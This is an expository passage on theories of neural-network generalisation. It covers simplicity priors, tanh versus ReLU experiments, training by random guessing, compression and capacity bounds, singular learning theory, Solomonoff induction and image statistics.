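A correlation between the prior and the trained network could be due to some other property that produces both. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the earlier work, which had no good way to greatly weaken the preference for simple functions. In the paper on the "inbuilt Occam's razor", they found a way to do this by replacing the ReLU with tanh, an activation function that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1.

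With small weights, tanh hardly distorts its input, and similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer. With large weights, tanh behaves almost like a switch. It turns 0.5 into 0.46, but if a weight first multiplies the input by 8, 0.5 becomes 0.999 and −0.5 becomes −0.999. After many such layers, two nearly identical inputs can give unrelated outputs. Physicists call the first regime ordered and the second chaotic. In their supplement, Mingard, Rees and colleagues prove that the prior becomes uniform in the chaotic extreme, so random weights favour no function over any other.

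The experiment compared two versions of a ten-layer network with the same seven yes-or-no inputs. One version drew its weights with a spread of 1, at the border of the chaotic regime, and the other with a spread of 8. Even in the second version, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this preference for simplicity was too weak to help much with generalisation.

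The reason is that complicated functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−*K*), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely overall. If the probability falls only half as fast, the complicated functions win. These are the relative totals for three levels:

| Complexity | Number of functions | Total if each has weight 2^(−*K*) | Total if each has weight 2^(−*K*/2) |
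|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 32 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1 | 1,024 |
| 40 | About 1 trillion | 1 | About 1 million |

In the last column, any single function of complexity 10 is 32,768 times as likely as any single function of complexity 40. But there are so many more functions of complexity 40 that a random draw is about 32,768 times as likely to produce one of them as one of complexity 10. The network with a spread of 1 was close to the third column, with a nearly flat distribution over complexity, while the network with a spread of 8 produced mostly complicated functions. Reporting that a network "has a simplicity bias" is therefore not very informative without reporting how strong the bias is.

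Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half. On simple targets, the network with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors, and it often learned a function even simpler than the target. The other network usually learned one that was too complicated. Both did badly on very complicated targets.

They also tried discarding every trained network whose function exceeded a certain complexity. This greatly reduced the error of a learner with no preferences, and the error grew steadily as they relaxed the limit. For the network with a spread of 1, the limit hardly mattered once it was high enough to allow the target, because the network seldom learned more complicated functions anyway. A strong enough preference for simple functions can therefore substitute for a limit on complexity.

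Finally, they predicted, without any training, how complex the trained networks' functions would be. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a chance of about (1 − ε)^*m* of fitting *m* random training examples. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on one input in 128 has a 61% chance of fitting them all, and one that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs has a chance of about 0.1%. For each level of complexity, they averaged this chance over the five functions with the fewest errors and multiplied it by the prior probability of that level. The predictions matched the main trends in networks trained with a variant of SGD, for both spreads, several targets and various amounts of training data.

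This is strong evidence on the new prediction test. On the intervention test, it is less clear what the experiment shows about architecture. Mingard and colleagues describe the prior as determined by the architecture, but both versions had the same layers, connections and activation function, and differed in the spread of their random starting weights. Larger starting weights might also affect training in ways unrelated to the prior, although the prediction worked without taking SGD into account.

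For real images, the evidence is only qualitative because the networks are too big for the full calculation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, increasing the spread or the number of layers made fully connected tanh networks generalise worse, and a larger spread shifted the prior towards more complicated functions.

### Which parts of the network matter

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) changed the architecture. They gave networks random weights, computed the outputs over a regular grid of inputs, and measured how quickly the outputs varied across the grid, treating faster variation as greater complexity. They also measured how compressible the outputs were and how well low-order polynomials fitted them, and the measures largely agreed.

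| Lowers complexity | Little effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Width | Tanh, sine and Gaussian activation functions |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Size of the biases (constants added to a unit's input) | More layers |
| Layer normalisation | | Larger weights |
| | | Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does |

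The effects of depth and weight size depend on the activation function. ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight size tested, whereas the functions computed by tanh and sine networks became much more complex as either increased. One reason is that doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, so larger weights stretch the function without making it more jagged, provided the biases grow to match. With tanh, doubling the input changes the function's shape. Layer normalisation also removes the effect of weight size, because it rescales the signals before they reach the activation function.

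Neural networks therefore don't all favour simple functions. Teney and colleagues built one with no preference for slowly varying functions over rapidly varying ones. It had a single layer of sine units with fixed frequencies, and with random weights its outputs looked like white noise. SGD could train it, but it was practically useless on new inputs.

Teney and colleagues argue that people often overlook a selection effect. Researchers kept ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation because networks with these parts worked well, so the networks in common use are a biased sample of the possible ones. The usual explanation for the popularity of these parts is that they make training numerically easier, but Teney and colleagues suggest that a preference for simple functions may be another reason.

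By the intervention test, this is better evidence about architecture than changing the spread of the weights. Teney and colleagues report that a random network's complexity correlates strongly with its complexity after training, and that an architecture favouring complex functions can do better on some tasks, including modular arithmetic. A preference for simplicity therefore helps only on some data, and whether we should expect simple functions to be right is a separate question. Complexity is also a crude summary of a function. Random ReLU and tanh networks produce visibly different patterns even when their complexity scores are similar, and two equally simple functions can give different answers on a new input.

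### Fitting the data by guesswork

If the prior explains generalisation, networks trained without SGD should generalise too. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tests this with several training methods that don't use gradients. The crudest draws weights uniformly at random until they classify every training example correctly. The paper reports that networks trained with these methods also generalise, and that generalisation does not depend strongly on the choice of optimiser.

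Guessing is practical only with very small training sets, because fitting the labels takes 1/P(*S*) draws on average. That is about a million draws with 20 examples, two classes and no helpful bias, and more than 10²¹⁷ in the worked example above, where the probability is e⁻⁵⁰⁰. We therefore can't use guessing experiments to measure directly how much SGD contributes when a network learns from thousands of images or more.

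SGD can affect generalisation even when there are few training examples. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared random networks that fitted the training data with networks trained by SGD. Making the networks wider improved generalisation, which they attribute to SGD rather than the architecture. Making them deeper worsened generalisation similarly in both kinds of network, so they attribute that effect to the architecture.

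These results are compatible with those of Chiang and colleagues, because guessing can produce networks that generalise well even if only SGD makes good use of extra width. The measurements of untrained networks support this, since a prior that doesn't change with width can't explain why wider networks do better. Teney and colleagues found that width had no effect on the complexity of random networks, and Valle Pérez and colleagues likewise expected the prior to change little as a network gains weights.

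Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved a similar result for matrix factorisation, a simplified problem in which the learner represents a matrix as a product of several others, like the layers of a network. Guessing generalises worse as the matrices get wider, and they describe this as the first standard case in which guessing is provably inferior to gradient descent. Guessing improves with depth, however, which is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed in neural networks. The supplement by Mingard and colleagues cites a proof that depth strengthens one form of simplicity bias in infinitely wide ReLU networks, while depth destroys it in tanh networks with large weights. The effect of depth on the bias therefore depends on the activation function, the weights and the task.

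*Deep lifts* explains in more detail how an architecture can favour good functions. It proves for ReLU networks that a random choice among all fitting weights generalises when a small network can compute the true function. To show that the small network's function occupies a large share of the weight space, Madhow and Wang copy the small network into one part of the large one. They then set the biases of the spare units low enough that the ReLUs always output zero, so the weights on those units' outgoing connections can take any value without affecting the result. The copied weights can also vary a little, as long as the outputs stay within the allowed tolerance.

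Suppose the small network has width 5 and depth 3, and the large one has width 100 and depth 10. The large network has over 90,000 weights, but the bound depends on the product of the widths and depths, 5 × 3 × 100 × 10 = 15,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs many more than 15,000 examples, but it does not need many more than the large network could memorise.

The theorem assumes that the small network matches the true function to within half the tolerance on every possible input, and that the labels are correct. Another theorem by Madhow and Wang relaxes the second assumption. If someone has altered *m* of the *n* labels by a limited amount, the bound becomes roughly *W*(*wD* + *m*)*d*/*n*, provided the large network has enough spare width and can have large enough weights. The bound still holds because the network can fit each wrong label with a narrow spike that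 hardly affects other inputs. This may help explain how a network can memorise some bad labels and still generalise, although the bound is weak when a constant share of the labels is wrong.

The guarantee gets weaker as the large network grows in width or depth. It shows that choosing a network much larger than necessary does limited harm, but it doesn't explain why a larger network would do better. On the rival sources test, the prior explains well why small networks generalise at all on simple tasks, and SGD remains a strong candidate for explaining why extra width helps. Mingard and colleagues make a similar concession about more advanced systems. They expect SGD to help networks learn useful internal features, and they expect much of the progress in large models such as GPT-4 to come from biases the optimiser adds to the initial preference for simplicity.

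## Why would a preference for simple functions succeed?

A preference for simple functions would explain the accuracy of ordinary networks only if simple functions tend to be right. The preference is useless on random labels, because no simple function fits them.

Sterkenburg and colleagues break the usual explanation into three steps. Training must somehow choose among the many functions that fit the data. Researchers notice that the chosen functions are smooth, or have small weights or short descriptions, and call this a preference for simplicity. They then assume that this preference is good. Sterkenburg and colleagues object mainly to the last step, and they think the word "simplicity" makes it sound better supported than it is.

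### What classical theory proves

Classical learning theory is about the gap between a function's error on the training examples and its error on new inputs from the same source. If we pick a single function before seeing any data, the two errors will probably be close. But a learner searches a class of functions, and a large class may contain some that fit the training examples by luck.

The theory measures this danger by the capacity of the class. For yes-or-no labels, capacity is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a capacity of three, because they can separate the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but no set of four points in all sixteen. If the capacity is finite, with enough examples the gap is probably small for every function in the class at once, whatever the source of the data. There is no such guarantee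 when the capacity is infinite.

This theorem holds whether or not the world is simple, but it doesn't guarantee low error. A small class might contain only functions with high error, so one must still explain why the class suited the task.

A small class can contain arbitrarily complicated functions. Suppose we make 256 tables, each of which labels every possible image by coin toss, and let a learner choose one. With 50,000 training images, there is a 95% chance that every table's training error is within about 1 percentage point of its error on new images. Both errors will be close to 50%, but the guarantee is as strong as it would be for 256 simple functions.

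Large networks can fit random labels, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them. If a random tenth of all yes-or-no labels are wrong, no function can have an error below 10% on new labels. A network that fits its training labels perfectly then has a gap of at least 10 points between its training error and its error on new labels, however many examples it trains on. The newer accounts are instead based on the simplicity of the one function that training finds, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for this.

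### Simple in which language?

One way to measure simplicity is to count adjustable numbers. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the functions sin(α*x*) have only one, α, and yet infinite capacity. Suppose we label a point "+" when the sine is above zero and "−" when it is below. These values of α produce four different labellings of the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001:

| Labels at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 | α | α*x* at the three points |
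|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | π | 0.1π, 0.01π, 0.001π |
| +, −, + | 101π | 10.1π, 1.01π, 0.101π |
| −, −, + | 111π | 11.1π, 1.11π, 0.111π |
| −, −, − | 1,111π | 111.1π, 11.11π, 1.111π |

The sine is positive between 0 and π, negative between π and 2π, and so on. A 1 in the tens place of α/π makes the first label negative, a 1 in the hundreds place does the same for the second, and a 1 in the thousands place for the third. We can add a fourth point, 0.0001, using the next digit for its label, and continue for as long as we like, because the single number α stores all the labels.

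Description length has a similar problem, because a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. For general-purpose programming languages, the difference is at most the length of a translator between them. But the translator may be longer than the descriptions we want to compare, and then which function counts as simpler can depend on the choice of language.

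### The case that existing theory is enough

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation. He shows that a polynomial with terms up to *x*¹⁵⁰ can behave much like a neural network. For each term, the training objective includes a penalty of γ*ʲ* times the square of the coefficient of *xʲ*, where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 2 on *x* but 1,024 on *x*¹⁰. The polynomial therefore uses high powers only when lower powers cannot fit the data. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also pass through pure noise.

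In another comparison, a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well as ordinary 2nd-order and 15th-order polynomials, regardless of the amount of data. So a flexible model with a preference for simple functions can do well where a fixed restriction would be too tight or too loose.

Wilson also points to bounds that apply to individual functions. Before seeing the data, we assign each possible function *h* a weight P(*h*), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

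error on new inputs ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of independent training examples. The proof is short. For one function chosen in advance, the chance that its training error is too low by more than *t* is at most e^(−2*nt*²). We can accept a total risk δ of being wrong and allot each function the share P(*h*)δ. Setting e^(−2*nt*²) equal to that share and solving for *t* gives the square root.

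To apply this to a network, we choose a method of compression in advance and set P(*h*) to 2^(−*C*), where *C* is the size of the compressed network in bits. (Each file must mark its own end, so that the weights don't add up to more than 1.) For a network of 3,200 bits, ln(1/P(*h*)) is about 2,218. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, we add ln 20, which is about 3, divide by 100,000 and take the square root. The result is 0.149. These are the bounds for several sizes:

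| Size of the compressed network | Largest gap, as a share of inputs |
|---|---|
| 320 bits | 0.05 |
| 3,200 bits | 0.15 |
| 32,000 bits | 0.47 |
| 32 million bits (a million weights of 32 bits, uncompressed) | 14.9, which says nothing |

Networks can be compressible enough for this to be useful. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues, who used a related bound to guarantee an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights. He adds that larger networks often compress to smaller sizes after training, which would help explain why extra weights can improve generalisation. He says it is still an open question why larger networks compress better.

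Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems produce compressible data far more often than chance would. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Uncompressed, 50,000 labels from ten classes take about 166,000 bits. If a 3,200-bit network could predict them all from the images, it would compress them about fiftyfold, which would practically never happen with random labels.

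The no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible problems, and nearly all of those are incompressible. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some learners do better than others on average if we give more weight to problems with short descriptions. On this view, one learner can succeed on many kinds of data because the data tend to have low complexity and the learner favours simple functions.

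### What the bound leaves open

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that a compression bound is tight only when the functions that fit the data are short in the chosen code. Lotfi and colleagues point in defence to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets, but this assumes what we wanted to explain, which is why real data should have the right structure.

The proof of the bound makes the reply easy to understand, because we choose how to divide the risk of failure among the functions. Suppose the same network takes 3,200 bits in one code and 32,000 in another. The bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.15 with the first code and 0.47 with the second, although the network makes the same mistakes. The theorem would still hold if we gave the largest weights to functions that look very complicated to us.

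The bound is also loose for networks that memorise wrong labels. Suppose the 50,000 labels are yes or no and a random tenth of them are wrong. Recording which ones are wrong usually takes about 23,400 bits, so a network that fits all the labels can't be much smaller than that. The bound on its gap is then about 0.40, even if the real gap is close to the unavoidable 0.10.

Still, this is a theorem about individual functions, and the phrase "no such theorem" gives it too little credit. Anyone who fixes a code, then trains a network and finds that it compresses to 3,200 bits has good reason to expect a modest gap between training and test error, without assuming that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues themselves note that Wilson's version is essentially a classical method for trading fit against complexity. The theorem doesn't explain why such a small network could fit the photographs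 at all.

### The same gap in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory tries to explain generalisation by the geometry of a network's weights. Many changes to the weights barely alter the network's function, and some functions allow far more of these changes than others. The theory models the network as a Bayesian learner, for which the solutions that allow the most such changes provably come to dominate as the data grow without limit. Some of the theory's supporters took this to explain why networks tend to learn simple functions.

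Joar Skalse objects in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that slack and simplicity need not go together. We can see this in a learner with a single weight θ that computes

f(*x*) = θ⁴ + (1 − θ⁴)*x*⁴

Every value of θ fits the training example f(1) = 1. When θ is 0 the function is *x*⁴, and when θ is 1 or −1 it is the constant 1, which most people would call simpler. But θ⁴ is very flat near 0. It stays below 0.0001 for all θ between −0.1 and 0.1, but it is within 0.0001 of 1 only when θ is within about 0.000025 of 1 or −1. The range of weights that gives nearly *x*⁴ is therefore about 2,000 times as wide as the range that gives nearly the constant.

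Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, largely accepted the point in his replies. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many weights can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data.

Skalse's explanation is that the prior over functions strongly favours low complexity and that SGD roughly follows it. When a commenter asked why low complexity should mean low test error, he answered that he was assuming real problems mostly have low complexity, and that nobody can prove this mathematically because it is an assumption about the world. His account therefore has the gap that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe.

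### Assuming a simple world

The most direct answer is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. He doesn't think we can ultimately justify the principle, but he argues that we need some starting point like it.

The physicists Henry Lin and Max Tegmark, with David Rolnick, give a more specific version of this argument. A function of *n* yes-or-no inputs can take 2*ⁿ* bits to write down, which for *n* above 260 is more than the number of atoms in the universe, so no real network could represent most such functions. But the functions that physicists care about often have symmetries, involve only local interactions and need only low powers of the variables, so a small network can represent them.

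Sterkenburg and colleagues find the general claim hard to believe and not very useful. If we cite the success of machine learning as evidence that the world is simple, we can't then use that simplicity to explain the success without arguing in a circle. To avoid this, we would need to measure the simplicity of the data separately from the success of machine learning.

Ebtekar and colleagues defend a preference for short programs without assuming that the world is simple. They start from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that combines the predictions of all possible programs, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If a prediction gives probability *p* to what happens, its loss is log₂(1/*p*) bits. The combination's total loss exceeds any single program's by at most about that program's length in bits. For a 100-bit program, the difference is at most about 100 bits, even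 over a million predictions.

They answer the problem of language by taking into account everything the learner already has access to. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but for someone with a copy, "Text of Hamlet" is enough to specify it. They call this background the learner's information vantage point. They prove that, relative to this vantage point, a rival can do much better than Solomonoff induction only if the rival's code contains extra information about the data, and that no procedure can create such information from nothing.

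In their example of a function on the numbers 0 to 18, a short program can select f(*x*) = *x* given only that 4 returns 4. No program of similar length could select the rival cubic from fewer than all three examples, because a program that did so would have to contain the answers.

This is a good argument for adopting the preference, but a weaker explanation of its success. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal method may still predict badly. If the data are coin tosses, it does no better than chance, and neither does any other method that isn't given the outcomes in advance. They ask Goldblum and colleagues what real data are supposed to be simple relative to, and why, but their theorem doesn't explain why our data are predictable either.

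Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because it would require unlimited computation, and the evidence that networks approximate it is preliminary. For example, randomly chosen weights favour functions that a narrow network can compute, but a narrow network is not the same as a short program.

### Simple datasets and the structure of photographs

People may also make their datasets simple. They choose what to photograph, they crop and centre the pictures, and they sort them into categories that they find easy to tell apart. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that this could leave simple patterns in the data even though nobody put any particular pattern there. The idea is more plausible for a curated set of images than for text from the internet, most of which people didn't write to build a dataset.

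A more modest approach is to explain success one domain at a time. Batterman and Woodward do this for images in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025). They start with photographs of trees, rocks and a stream that Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek took in a New Jersey park in the 1990s. The variation in these pictures was weaker at finer scales, and its power fell by a factor of about 3.5 each time the scale halved. When Ruderman and Bialek averaged the pixels in blocks of up to 32 by 32 and rescaled the contrast, the distribution of contrast stayed the same.

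This pattern is robust. When Ruderman turned every pixel black or white, the exponent that describes the pattern hardly changed. He attributed the pattern to the objects in the scene. Two pixels on the same object tend to have similar brightness, and the chance that they lie on the same object falls with distance in a regular way, because objects appear in many sizes.

Later researchers found similar regularities in handwritten digits, pictures of clothes, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not in images made of independent random pixels. Batterman and Woodward suggest that a preference for smooth functions suits image data because brightness usually changes slowly across an image. This account does well on the independent description test, because anyone can measure these regularities without training a network.

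This last step has a gap, because images can be smooth, in that nearby pixels are similar, without the classifier being smooth, in that similar images get similar outputs. The correlations between pairs of pixels that images share also can't be enough to tell cats from dogs, and Batterman and Woodward argue that networks must learn relations among many pixels at once. They cite evidence that the weights of trained networks develop strong correlations, but this only indirectly supports a claim about what the networks use.

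### Where the usual preference fails

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues tested whether a different preference would work better. They replaced the ReLU with a curve fitted to each task. They measured a network's complexity by its total variation, which is how much its output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples. For example, outputs of 0, 0.5 and 1 have a total variation of 1, while outputs of 0, 1, 0 and 1 have a total variation of 3.

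The fitted curves were hardly better than the ReLU at classifying digits, clothes, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended very close to the GELU, a smoother version already in wide use. Teney and colleagues conclude that the usual preference is close to ideal for these tasks, probably because researchers spent years choosing designs that did well on them.

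They then used the same images but trained the networks to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a handwritten 7. ReLU networks did worse at this, and fitted curves clearly helped by allowing functions that vary more. The training objective and the form of the answer both changed, but the images stayed the same, so the statistics of images can't be the whole reason a preference for smooth functions works.

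The ReLU is often a poor match for data in tables, because a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly. On 16 such datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data with a series of questions about individual columns. Replacing the ReLU with fitted curves removed the difference. Simple functions worked best for some tables and complicated ones for others. Wilson cites a proof by Goldblum and colleagues that even convolutional networks have a useful bias for tables. This is compatible with the networks' poorer results, since a bias can be much better than none and still not be the best available.

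A preference for simplicity can also make a network rely on the wrong feature. Teney and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph in each training image, and both indicated the label. A ReLU network learned to use only the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function made the network rely more on the photograph, but after long enough training it again relied mostly on the simpler digit.

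The largest differences were on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition. A single activation curve fitted to all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for the ReLU. These experiments used small fully connected networks.

Modular addition takes one short line of code, so it is very simple by program length. But its output repeatedly jumps back to zero, and ReLU networks are slow to learn it. Whether a preference for simple functions should help on this task depends on how we measure simplicity. Total variation, which measures how much a function's output rises and falls, doesn't determine accuracy on its own. On images of house numbers, Teney and colleagues found networks with the same complexity by this measure but different accuracy.
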